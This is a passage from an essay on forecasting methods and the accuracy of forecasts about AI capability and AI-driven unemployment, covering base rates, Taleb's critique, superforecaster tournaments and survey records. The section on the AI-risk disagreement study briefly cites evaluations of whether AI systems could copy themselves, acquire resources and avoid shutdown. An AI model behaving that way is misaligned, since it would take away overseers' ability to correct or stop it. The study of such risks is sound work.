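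The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages toward 0 or 100%. A common formula replaces the average p with pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). An average of 70% stays at 70% with a = 1, becomes 84% with a = 2, and becomes 97% with a = 4. Collins explains that the push simulates what would happen if the forecasters shared their information. If they all have the same information already, 70% is right. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that the push should be stronger when the forecasters' viewpoints are more diverse. An average of forecasts from the heads of AI companies, who share most of their evidence, should be pushed little or not at all.

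The formula can push the average the wrong way when an event is unlikely. Suppose the base rate is 5% and four forecasters each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Together, their evidence justifies 51%, but the formula with a = 2 would lower the 10% average to 1%. Forecasters should push an average away from the base rate they started with, which was 50% in the first example and 5% in this one.

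### Rare events and extreme outcomes

The IARPA questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) concede in *False Dichotomy Alert* that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody knows how quickly the gains shrink, because nobody has tested the methods on such events.

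Forecasters of rare disasters get too little feedback to learn from, because the rarer an event is, the more questions it takes to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If events have a 25% chance, a forecaster who says 25% will usually pull clearly ahead of one who says 75% after about a dozen independent questions. If the chance is 1% and the worse forecaster says 3%, it takes about 400 questions. If the chance is 0.1% and the worse forecaster says 0.3%, it takes about 4,000.

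Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with huge consequences, raises a different objection. He and others had called superforecasting a "masquerade", and *False Dichotomy Alert* was the reply. In their answer to it, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that someone can be good at predicting whether a threshold will be crossed and still know nothing about how far beyond it events will go. If X is the damage, K a threshold and P(x) the chance that the damage exceeds x, then the expected damage from events beyond the threshold is

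K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

A yes-or-no forecast covers only the first term. The size of the second term depends on how slowly the chance of a disaster falls as its size grows, which the tail index, α, measures. In a standard model of extreme events, doubling the size of a disaster divides its chance by 2^α, and disasters larger than K have an average size of K × α/(α − 1).

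Suppose two diseases each have a 5% chance of causing an epidemic that kills more than a million people. If α is 3 for one and 1.1 for the other, epidemics that pass a million deaths will kill 1.5 million people on average in the first case and 11 million in the second. A forecaster who gives both a perfect 5% can't tell them apart. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for pandemics and wars, and the model then has no finite average at all. (In reality, the size of the world's population sets a limit.)

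Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the two approaches complement each other. Forecasters estimate how likely a disaster is, and governments decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing one. In an illustration based loosely on the tournament, a government that wants warning of 84% of events has to accept false alarms in 50% of the cases where nothing happens if it relies on superforecasters, and in 67% if it relies on ordinary ones. They also argue that precautions depend on probabilities even when nobody states them, because otherwise anyone with a frightening story about a particle accelerator could stop it from being built.

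Taleb and colleagues ask what a military planner would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%. The planner would probably change nothing, but a president whose estimate of the chance of a pandemic rose from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019 might have acted. Taleb is right that a single yes-or-no question misses the size of a disaster, though governments still need probabilities to decide which disasters to prepare for. Forecasters can partly answer his objection by giving probabilities for several sizes, such as unemployment above 10%, 20% and 40%. Unemployment also can't exceed 100%, so its extremes are more limited than those of wars.

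### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked groups of 13 and 34 people for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which could be checked in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasts did on two subjects. The first was which of about 20 countries would openly become nuclear powers, and India, Pakistan and North Korea did. The second was which of 40 possible border changes and secessions would happen, and nine did.

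| Subject and horizon | Always forecasting no change | Using the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
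| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These are average Brier scores, so lower is better. People beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years, even though it used frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. But the base rate also gave Japan and Pakistan the same chance of becoming a nuclear power, which no informed person would do. The result shows that knowledge of particular countries beats a crude reference class, but not whether it would beat a careful one. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that strong forces deterred most countries from building the bomb, named South Asia and North Korea as the likely exceptions, and put North Korea five to ten years away. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

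Specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists ranked a country that became a nuclear power above one that didn't 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. Even this difference is uncertain, because there were so few forecasters and only three new nuclear powers. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, attributes such high figures to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

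Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the hazard stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). Most people who gave 10% or more for five years gave less for the longer periods than this calculation implies. A skeptic who considers mass unemployment unlikely within five years can make the same mistake by giving nearly the same figure for 25.

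The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. Specialists on nuclear weapons put it at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. People who doubt that a catastrophe will happen score better until it does, so a long run of good scores on rare events is weak evidence of skill.

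### Two groups that hardly moved

A disagreement about a catastrophe can be too large for any of these methods to settle. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. A 2022 tournament had found the same split. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts in the subject. The concerned group had 11 experts, whom the project's funder and the effective altruism community had recommended.

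The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public rather than to anything the skeptics had said.

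The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years explain little of it. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

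The two groups also agreed about what AI will be able to do. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about the effects. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The skeptics' highest estimate, 11%, was below the concerned group's lowest, 15%. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

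Much of this gap seems to come from different *priors*, the probabilities people hold before they look at the evidence in a particular case. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as predicted. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many less intelligent ones, including most of the large mammals on several continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

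Rosenberg and colleagues don't estimate how much of the gap these priors explain, and their study can't separate the priors' effect from that of other disagreements, such as how likely an AI is to develop goals that would lead it to kill people. Eight weeks of argument changed little, which suggests that the priors explain a large share. The study was small, and many participants said their forecasts were very speculative.

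If the priors are that far apart, new evidence can widen the gap before it closes it. By the end, the median skeptic put the probability of catastrophe at about 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Suppose both then saw evidence that was ten times more likely if catastrophe was coming than if it wasn't. The skeptic should move to 1.2% and the concerned participant to 71%, so the gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 70 even though both had updated correctly.

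Starting from a base rate would not have settled the argument, because both groups already had one, drawn from different reference classes. The superforecasters had also earned their reputation on questions that were mostly settled within a year. Many of the questions the two groups chose will have answers by 2030. If one group's forecasts about AI in 2030 turn out to be much better, that will be some reason to trust its forecasts about 2100, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much.

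## In which direction have forecasts of AI capability been wrong?

The pioneers of AI greatly underestimated how long machines would take to match people. Since 2021, most forecasters have instead expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. A forecaster who corrects for one of these errors can easily make the other worse.

### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years. His most quoted forecast is that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do. People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, traces it to 1960. Simon was far too early about capability, but he expected a mild effect on people's work. He thought they would do only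 somewhat less of a company's daily work and would keep their greatest advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service.

The British mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion in science. By 1970 he had moved the date 16 years later, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

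Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a bolder forecast to him, that a machine would match an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The reporter also called the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could explore the moon alone for months, although it could barely get down a corridor.

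Governments lost patience with slow progress. In 1966 a US advisory committee found no prospect of general machine translation, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. After a critical report in 1973, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then slumped.

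### Was the field as hyped as people say?

Muehlhauser thinks the usual story of AI hype is exaggerated. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterward discussed human-level AI as near. The 1980s boom was mostly about useful programs for narrow jobs. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, while money was still pouring in, to warn their colleagues against overselling.

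In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a survey about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. The 59% who expected it by 2022 were too early, so the field as a whole was too optimistic, though much less so than its most famous members.

Larger collections of forecasts are less useful than they look. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs. Most of the dates had not yet passed, so the analysis shows how people choose dates but is weak evidence of how accurate the dates are. Many of the forecasts also came from a few sources. In a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that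 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five from the earliest AI scientists. Both problems weaken the analysis as proof that AI is always 20 years away, which is how people often cite it.

The early forecasts failed for a reason that some people saw at the time. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, pointed out that a computer could imitate a process only if someone described it exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. He suspected that recognizing patterns or translating languages would need a machine in which no single part had an easily described job. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the methods of the day. Muehlhauser judges it largely correct, but AI researchers hardly answered it.

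Modern neural networks learn from examples instead of following a programmer's description, and they work much as Shannon guessed. If past failures should count for less once their cause has changed, the pioneers' record should have counted for much less once such networks began to work well in the 2010s. A forecaster who remembered only that AI researchers exaggerate had no way to notice that the cause had changed.

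### The surveys that fell behind

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast and six later. The researchers correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, but they also expected it to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020, and it had not.

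Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had put between four and ten years away.

Part of the error came from researchers not knowing what AI could already do. Three of the nine milestones had already happened when they answered. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Alexander suspects that people also choose a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five years for a moderately hard task, whatever year it is. The median forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys, which is halfway between keeping the same date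 and keeping the same wait.

The same habit would explain why forecasts of human-level AI hardly moved for so long. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2047. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023.

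These dates depend heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. People who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put human-level AI 17 years away, while people who gave the chance for specified years put it 34 years away. Both differences are larger than the 13-year shift that made headlines. Forecasts of particular milestones are better evidence, because they can be checked.

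### Four questions from 2022

In 2021 the best AI model solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a test built from high-school mathematics competitions. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for forecasts of future scores, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. But the forecasters overestimated how quickly AI models would get better at resisting deliberately misleading images.

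The 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, in which superforecasters and experts first split over AI and extinction, also included questions with earlier deadlines. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened on four of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

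| Outcome | Experts in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in dozens of academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' forecast on that question has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has a score of 0.95, so both were bad, and the experts' was only a little closer.

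The likelihood ratios favor the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1 on each of the four questions. A fair overall ratio is nearer 4 to 1 than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying them, because the questions are closer to a single test than to four separate ones. Scores rose on all four because language models improved faster than people expected.

The experts' more accurate forecasts on AI may not reflect greater insight. In the same tournament, experts in climate technology expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which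 made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps the AI experts understood their field better, or perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it, and AI happened to progress quickly.

The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled so far, and individual forecasters did not beat a formula that continued the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

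### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of that kind. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median forecast in the next survey in the series, in December 2024, was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after that survey. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

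*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) describes how a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers in November. Volunteers who maintain Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

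Some forecasters had been less surprised than others. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and AI company staff, along with separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025 the survey asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answer as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 50% by 2030.

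The panelists' reasons show how a base rate went wrong. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years is about 18%, close to the median expert's 20%. Others argued that AI could recombine known techniques but not invent new concepts. Those with high forecasts cited AI's rapid gains on difficult mathematics tests and a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date, although the solution came from his competitor OpenAI, and his remark was better evidence on this question than the 25-year record.

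The wording of the question also matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will probably earn an excellent score even though AI did what the question was about, because the institute can't accept a solution from September 2026 before late 2028. Mayland's 40% was also twice the median for 2030, because he gave more weight to Hassabis's remark. But quoting LEAP's low figure for 2027 as a pure capability forecast is unfair to the panel.

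That doesn't excuse every forecast. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, had a median forecast of December 2035 in the summer of 2026. The question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Those conditions add some delay, but not nine years. Only 17 people had answered, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

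Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, took part in LEAP and gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He had thought AI might do well on hard problems with known answers but still lack new ideas. He had also underestimated progress on problems with known answers. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

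Progress in mathematics may be a misleading guide to progress in other work. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Several optimists on the panel gave this as a reason for expecting progress in mathematics. Few jobs offer such a test, and nobody can learn within minutes whether a company's new strategy or a patient's treatment was right. Forecasters should expect similar surprises mainly in work that computers can check, such as much of programming.

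### Forecasts that were too bold

Some recent forecasts still overestimated how fast AI would advance. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, listed 11 in September, of which five had been settled. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it grades as missed are Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Hinton's about radiologists. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

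Todd scored several groups of forecasters against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026, and thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18. By his account, AI experts underestimated the speed of progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it more. Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might match people by 2030, so he has an interest in this result, but he also publishes his own misses, and the scores he cites are easy to check.

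*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent scenario, describes how AI could come to surpass people in 2027. The team later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. Many readers had missed the difference. If a forecaster spreads the probability over 20 years, the most likely year can easily have less than a 15% chance.

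Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The scenario was therefore too fast overall, though closer than almost any other forecast. But it underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

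The forecasters who wrote the 2027 scenario have since changed their dates more than once. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that an AI system able to replace a company's whole human research staff would exist before 2029. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario, and all of them now expect such a system in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, so a forecast that depends on its estimate could easily move later again.

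Some short-range forecasts were about right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a similar survey from the year before. That survey's combined forecast was close on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

### Why steady progress looks sudden

Todd traces some of his errors to reading test scores on the wrong scale. On a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny but can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

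Suppose a model starts at 2% on a test and its odds of answering a question correctly quadruple each year. Its score rises to 8%, 25%, 57% and then 84%. Someone who saw the first year's gain of about six points and added six more each year would forecast about 25% for the fourth year. The gap of almost 60 points would look like a discontinuity, though the odds grew at the same rate all along. After 84%, the score will rise more slowly even if the odds keep quadrupling, so a forecast that extends the recent gains in a straight line would be too high.

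Todd's other error was harder to avoid. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last or fall back to the old one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, so they were too low when the faster trend continued. Choosing the midpoint was reasonable given what he knew, and it is what Kahneman and Tversky's procedure recommends, but it will produce errors in the same direction for as long as a new trend lasts.

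Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that asked about METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task that an AI model completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

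The same experts gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Their forecast for the end of 2026 implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, but going from 3.4 hours to eight by 2030 would mean each doubling takes more than two years. Experts may have reasons to expect such a slowdown, such as limits on money or computing power. The same pattern would also appear if they had chosen a year that sounded reasonable.

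The superforecasters have changed their forecasts more than the experts have. They now expect the eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years before the experts do. LEAP also asked in which year most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. It defines AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. A forecaster who learned from the 2022 tournament that superforecasters expect slower AI progress than experts do would now adjust superforecasters' predictions in the wrong direction.

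### How large a correction the record supports

AI forecasts in the 1960s were too early, but some recent ones have been too late. Researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 expected to wait an average of 6.6 years for the five milestones that ChatGPT met three months later. A forecaster who had doubled every wait because of the failures of the 1960s would have made this error worse, predicting 13 years. Doubling the waits in the 2016 survey would have moved its forecast for when AI could write a high-school essay from 2023, which was right, to 2030.

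The opposite rule, halving every wait, would have helped in 2022, although 3.3 years would still have been far too long. But it would have moved the 2016 forecast for essays to about 2020 and Good's 1962 date from 1978 to 1970. It would also have made the company leaders' forecasts for 2025 worse.

The number of settled questions behind each correction is small.

| Forecasters | Forecasts made | Time until the check | What the check covers | Result |
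|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists | 1957–1970 | Decades | 5 forecasts of human-level AI | Too early |
| Researchers in Grace's first survey | 2016 | 7 years | 12 milestones | 6 came sooner, 6 later |
| Researchers in Grace's second survey | 2022 | About a year | 9 milestones | All came sooner |
| Experts and superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Up to 3 years | 4 AI questions | All went faster than most expected |
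| LEAP panelists | 2025–26 | About a year | 3 measures of skill in mathematics and programming | All went faster than most expected |
| Company leaders tracked by AI Forecast Ledger | For 2025 | About a year | 3 misses | Too early |

The middle rows add up to 16 surprises in the same direction, but AI had already reached three of those milestones when the researchers answered. Most of the other 13 share one cause, the rapid improvement of large language models between 2022 and 2026. The failures of the 1960s also share a cause, researchers' attempts to write down rules for thinking. So there are about two long episodes, one in each direction. Laplace's rule, applied to one episode of each kind, gives a 50% chance that forecasters will expect too much in the next episode.

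In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They think this agreement strengthens the signal, but warn that the field has too few settled forecasts to measure anyone's calibration. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone who revised their forecasts had seen the same chatbots improve.

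Within an episode, errors tend to repeat, so a forecaster in late 2026 has some reason to expect the next year's progress to beat the typical forecast. That reason weakens as forecasters catch up, and it is of very little use for the 2030s, when the methods behind recent gains may have reached a limit or been replaced by better ones. A modest correction toward faster progress makes sense for forecasts of a year or two. For longer forecasts, it is better to keep the central date and widen the range on both sides, because past forecasts have been far off in both directions. Before making any correction, a forecaster should check what AI can already do.

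Forecasts of AI's effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities over the same five years. In 2025, Todd and most other forecasters expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Adoption was slightly faster than the LEAP panel expected: most panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The people who were furthest off about what AI could do in mathematics were about right about its effect on jobs, so forecasters can't apply a correction based on test scores to forecasts of unemployment.

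## How would a forecaster combine all this for AI and unemployment?

Will US unemployment average more than 10% in any calendar year from 2027 to 2031? Unlike most warnings about AI and jobs, this question has a threshold, a deadline and an official statistic to settle it. It is also close to the best-known warning, Amodei's in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year above 10% would count whatever the cause, including a banking crisis.

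### The record since 1948

No calendar year has averaged above 10% since the official monthly series began in 1948. The worst was 1982, at 9.7%, according to *Historical Unemployment Rates in the United States Since 1948*. The monthly rate jumped to 14.8% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses, but it fell below 10% by August, and the year averaged about 8%. For 2025, *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives 4.3%.

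That makes 78 years with none above 10%. By the rule of succession, the chance of five more such years is 79/80 × 80/81 × … × 83/84, which simplifies to 79/84. The chance of at least one year above 10% in the next five is therefore 5/84, or about 6%.

The starting point suggests a slightly lower figure. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so it would have to rise by more than six points within five years. The largest rise over any five-year period since 1948 was five points, from 4.6% in 2007 to 9.6% in 2010.

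### Adding the 1930s

A record that starts in 1948 leaves out the Great Depression. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1940 to date* puts unemployment at 14.6% in 1940 and 9.9% in 1941. Economists have reconstructed the earlier years from other records, and the usual estimates are above 10% for every year from 1931 to 1940, with a peak of about 25% in 1933. (Some economists count people on government relief jobs as employed, which lowers the figures for the later 1930s.)

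On those estimates, unemployment was above 10% in 10 of the 97 years from 1929 to 2025. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 11% for a single year and 44% for at least one year in five. Those figures are far too high because they treat one long slump as ten separate events. It makes more sense to count how often such a slump began, which was once in the 88 years when one could have begun, leaving out the nine years when the slump was already under way. The rule then gives 2/90, or 2.2%, for next year, and about 10% for the next five years.

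The Depression therefore raises the estimate from 6% to 10%. The government now insures bank deposits and the Federal Reserve acts faster in a crisis, but those protections were in place in 2008, and unemployment still averaged 9.6% two years later, less than half a point below the threshold. They are a weak reason to drop the Depression from the record. A forecaster who uses 5% or 6% for an ordinary recession is choosing a figure toward the low end.

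### Grilo's estimate and the objections to it

Vasco Grilo, who bets against people expecting AI to transform the economy soon, also started from the official record. He fitted power laws to the highest annual unemployment rates between 1948 and 2023. On a power law, doubling the unemployment rate always divides its probability by the same factor, so the fit gives a probability even for rates that have never occurred. Grilo tried fits to the two highest years, the three highest and so on up to all 76, and he had the most trust in those that used only the highest years.

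A fit to the eight years with the highest unemployment puts the chance of a year with unemployment above 10% at 1–2%, or very roughly 5–10% over five years. That agrees with the rule of succession. The same fit puts the chance of a year above 25% at less than 1 in 100,000. Grilo concluded that many people who worry about global catastrophes overestimate the chance of mass unemployment, although he expected arguments about AI to raise the figures.

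One reader objected that machines more capable than people have never existed, so we can't tell from the record what they would do. Another asked whether automation was speeding up and might one day eliminate jobs faster than new ones are created. Grilo replied that the world economy now grows thousands of times faster than it did among foragers, yet unemployment is still low. This is good evidence that faster growth alone doesn't put people out of work. It doesn't answer the objection that AI differs in kind from earlier machines, because all of that growth came while machines still needed people to guide them.

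A simpler objection is that the fit implies 25% unemployment should happen less than once in 100,000 years. It happened in the 1930s, 15 years before Grilo's data begin. A curve fitted to ordinary recessions can estimate the chance of a slightly worse one, which is what a 10% threshold requires, but it is of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe with a different cause.

*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a wager on a similar question. If unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause Grilo chooses. The bet favors Manheim only if he puts the chance above one in three, and he called the odds close to fair. He expected AI to progress quickly, but also thought American economic policy made a recession more likely. He thought AI companies would either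 succeed and displace workers or fail and bring down the stock market.

Unemployment has averaged above 8% in eight of the past 78 years, or about 10% of them, so Manheim needed a strong argument to put the chance at 33%. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, thought a fair bet would have given Manheim at least 3 to 1, which implies a chance of no more than 25%. With unemployment at 4.0% a month before 2027 begins, Manheim will very probably lose. His point that AI could raise unemployment by failing still applies to the longer question, because a crash in AI shares could cause a recession like those behind the base rate.

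### Five groups and three scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050: academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted made the final sample, 69 of them economists. Those economists were younger and more often European than the ones invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for this.

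Participants gave one set of forecasts that took everything into account. They then gave separate forecasts for three scenarios of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the *moderate* scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
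- In the *rapid* scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

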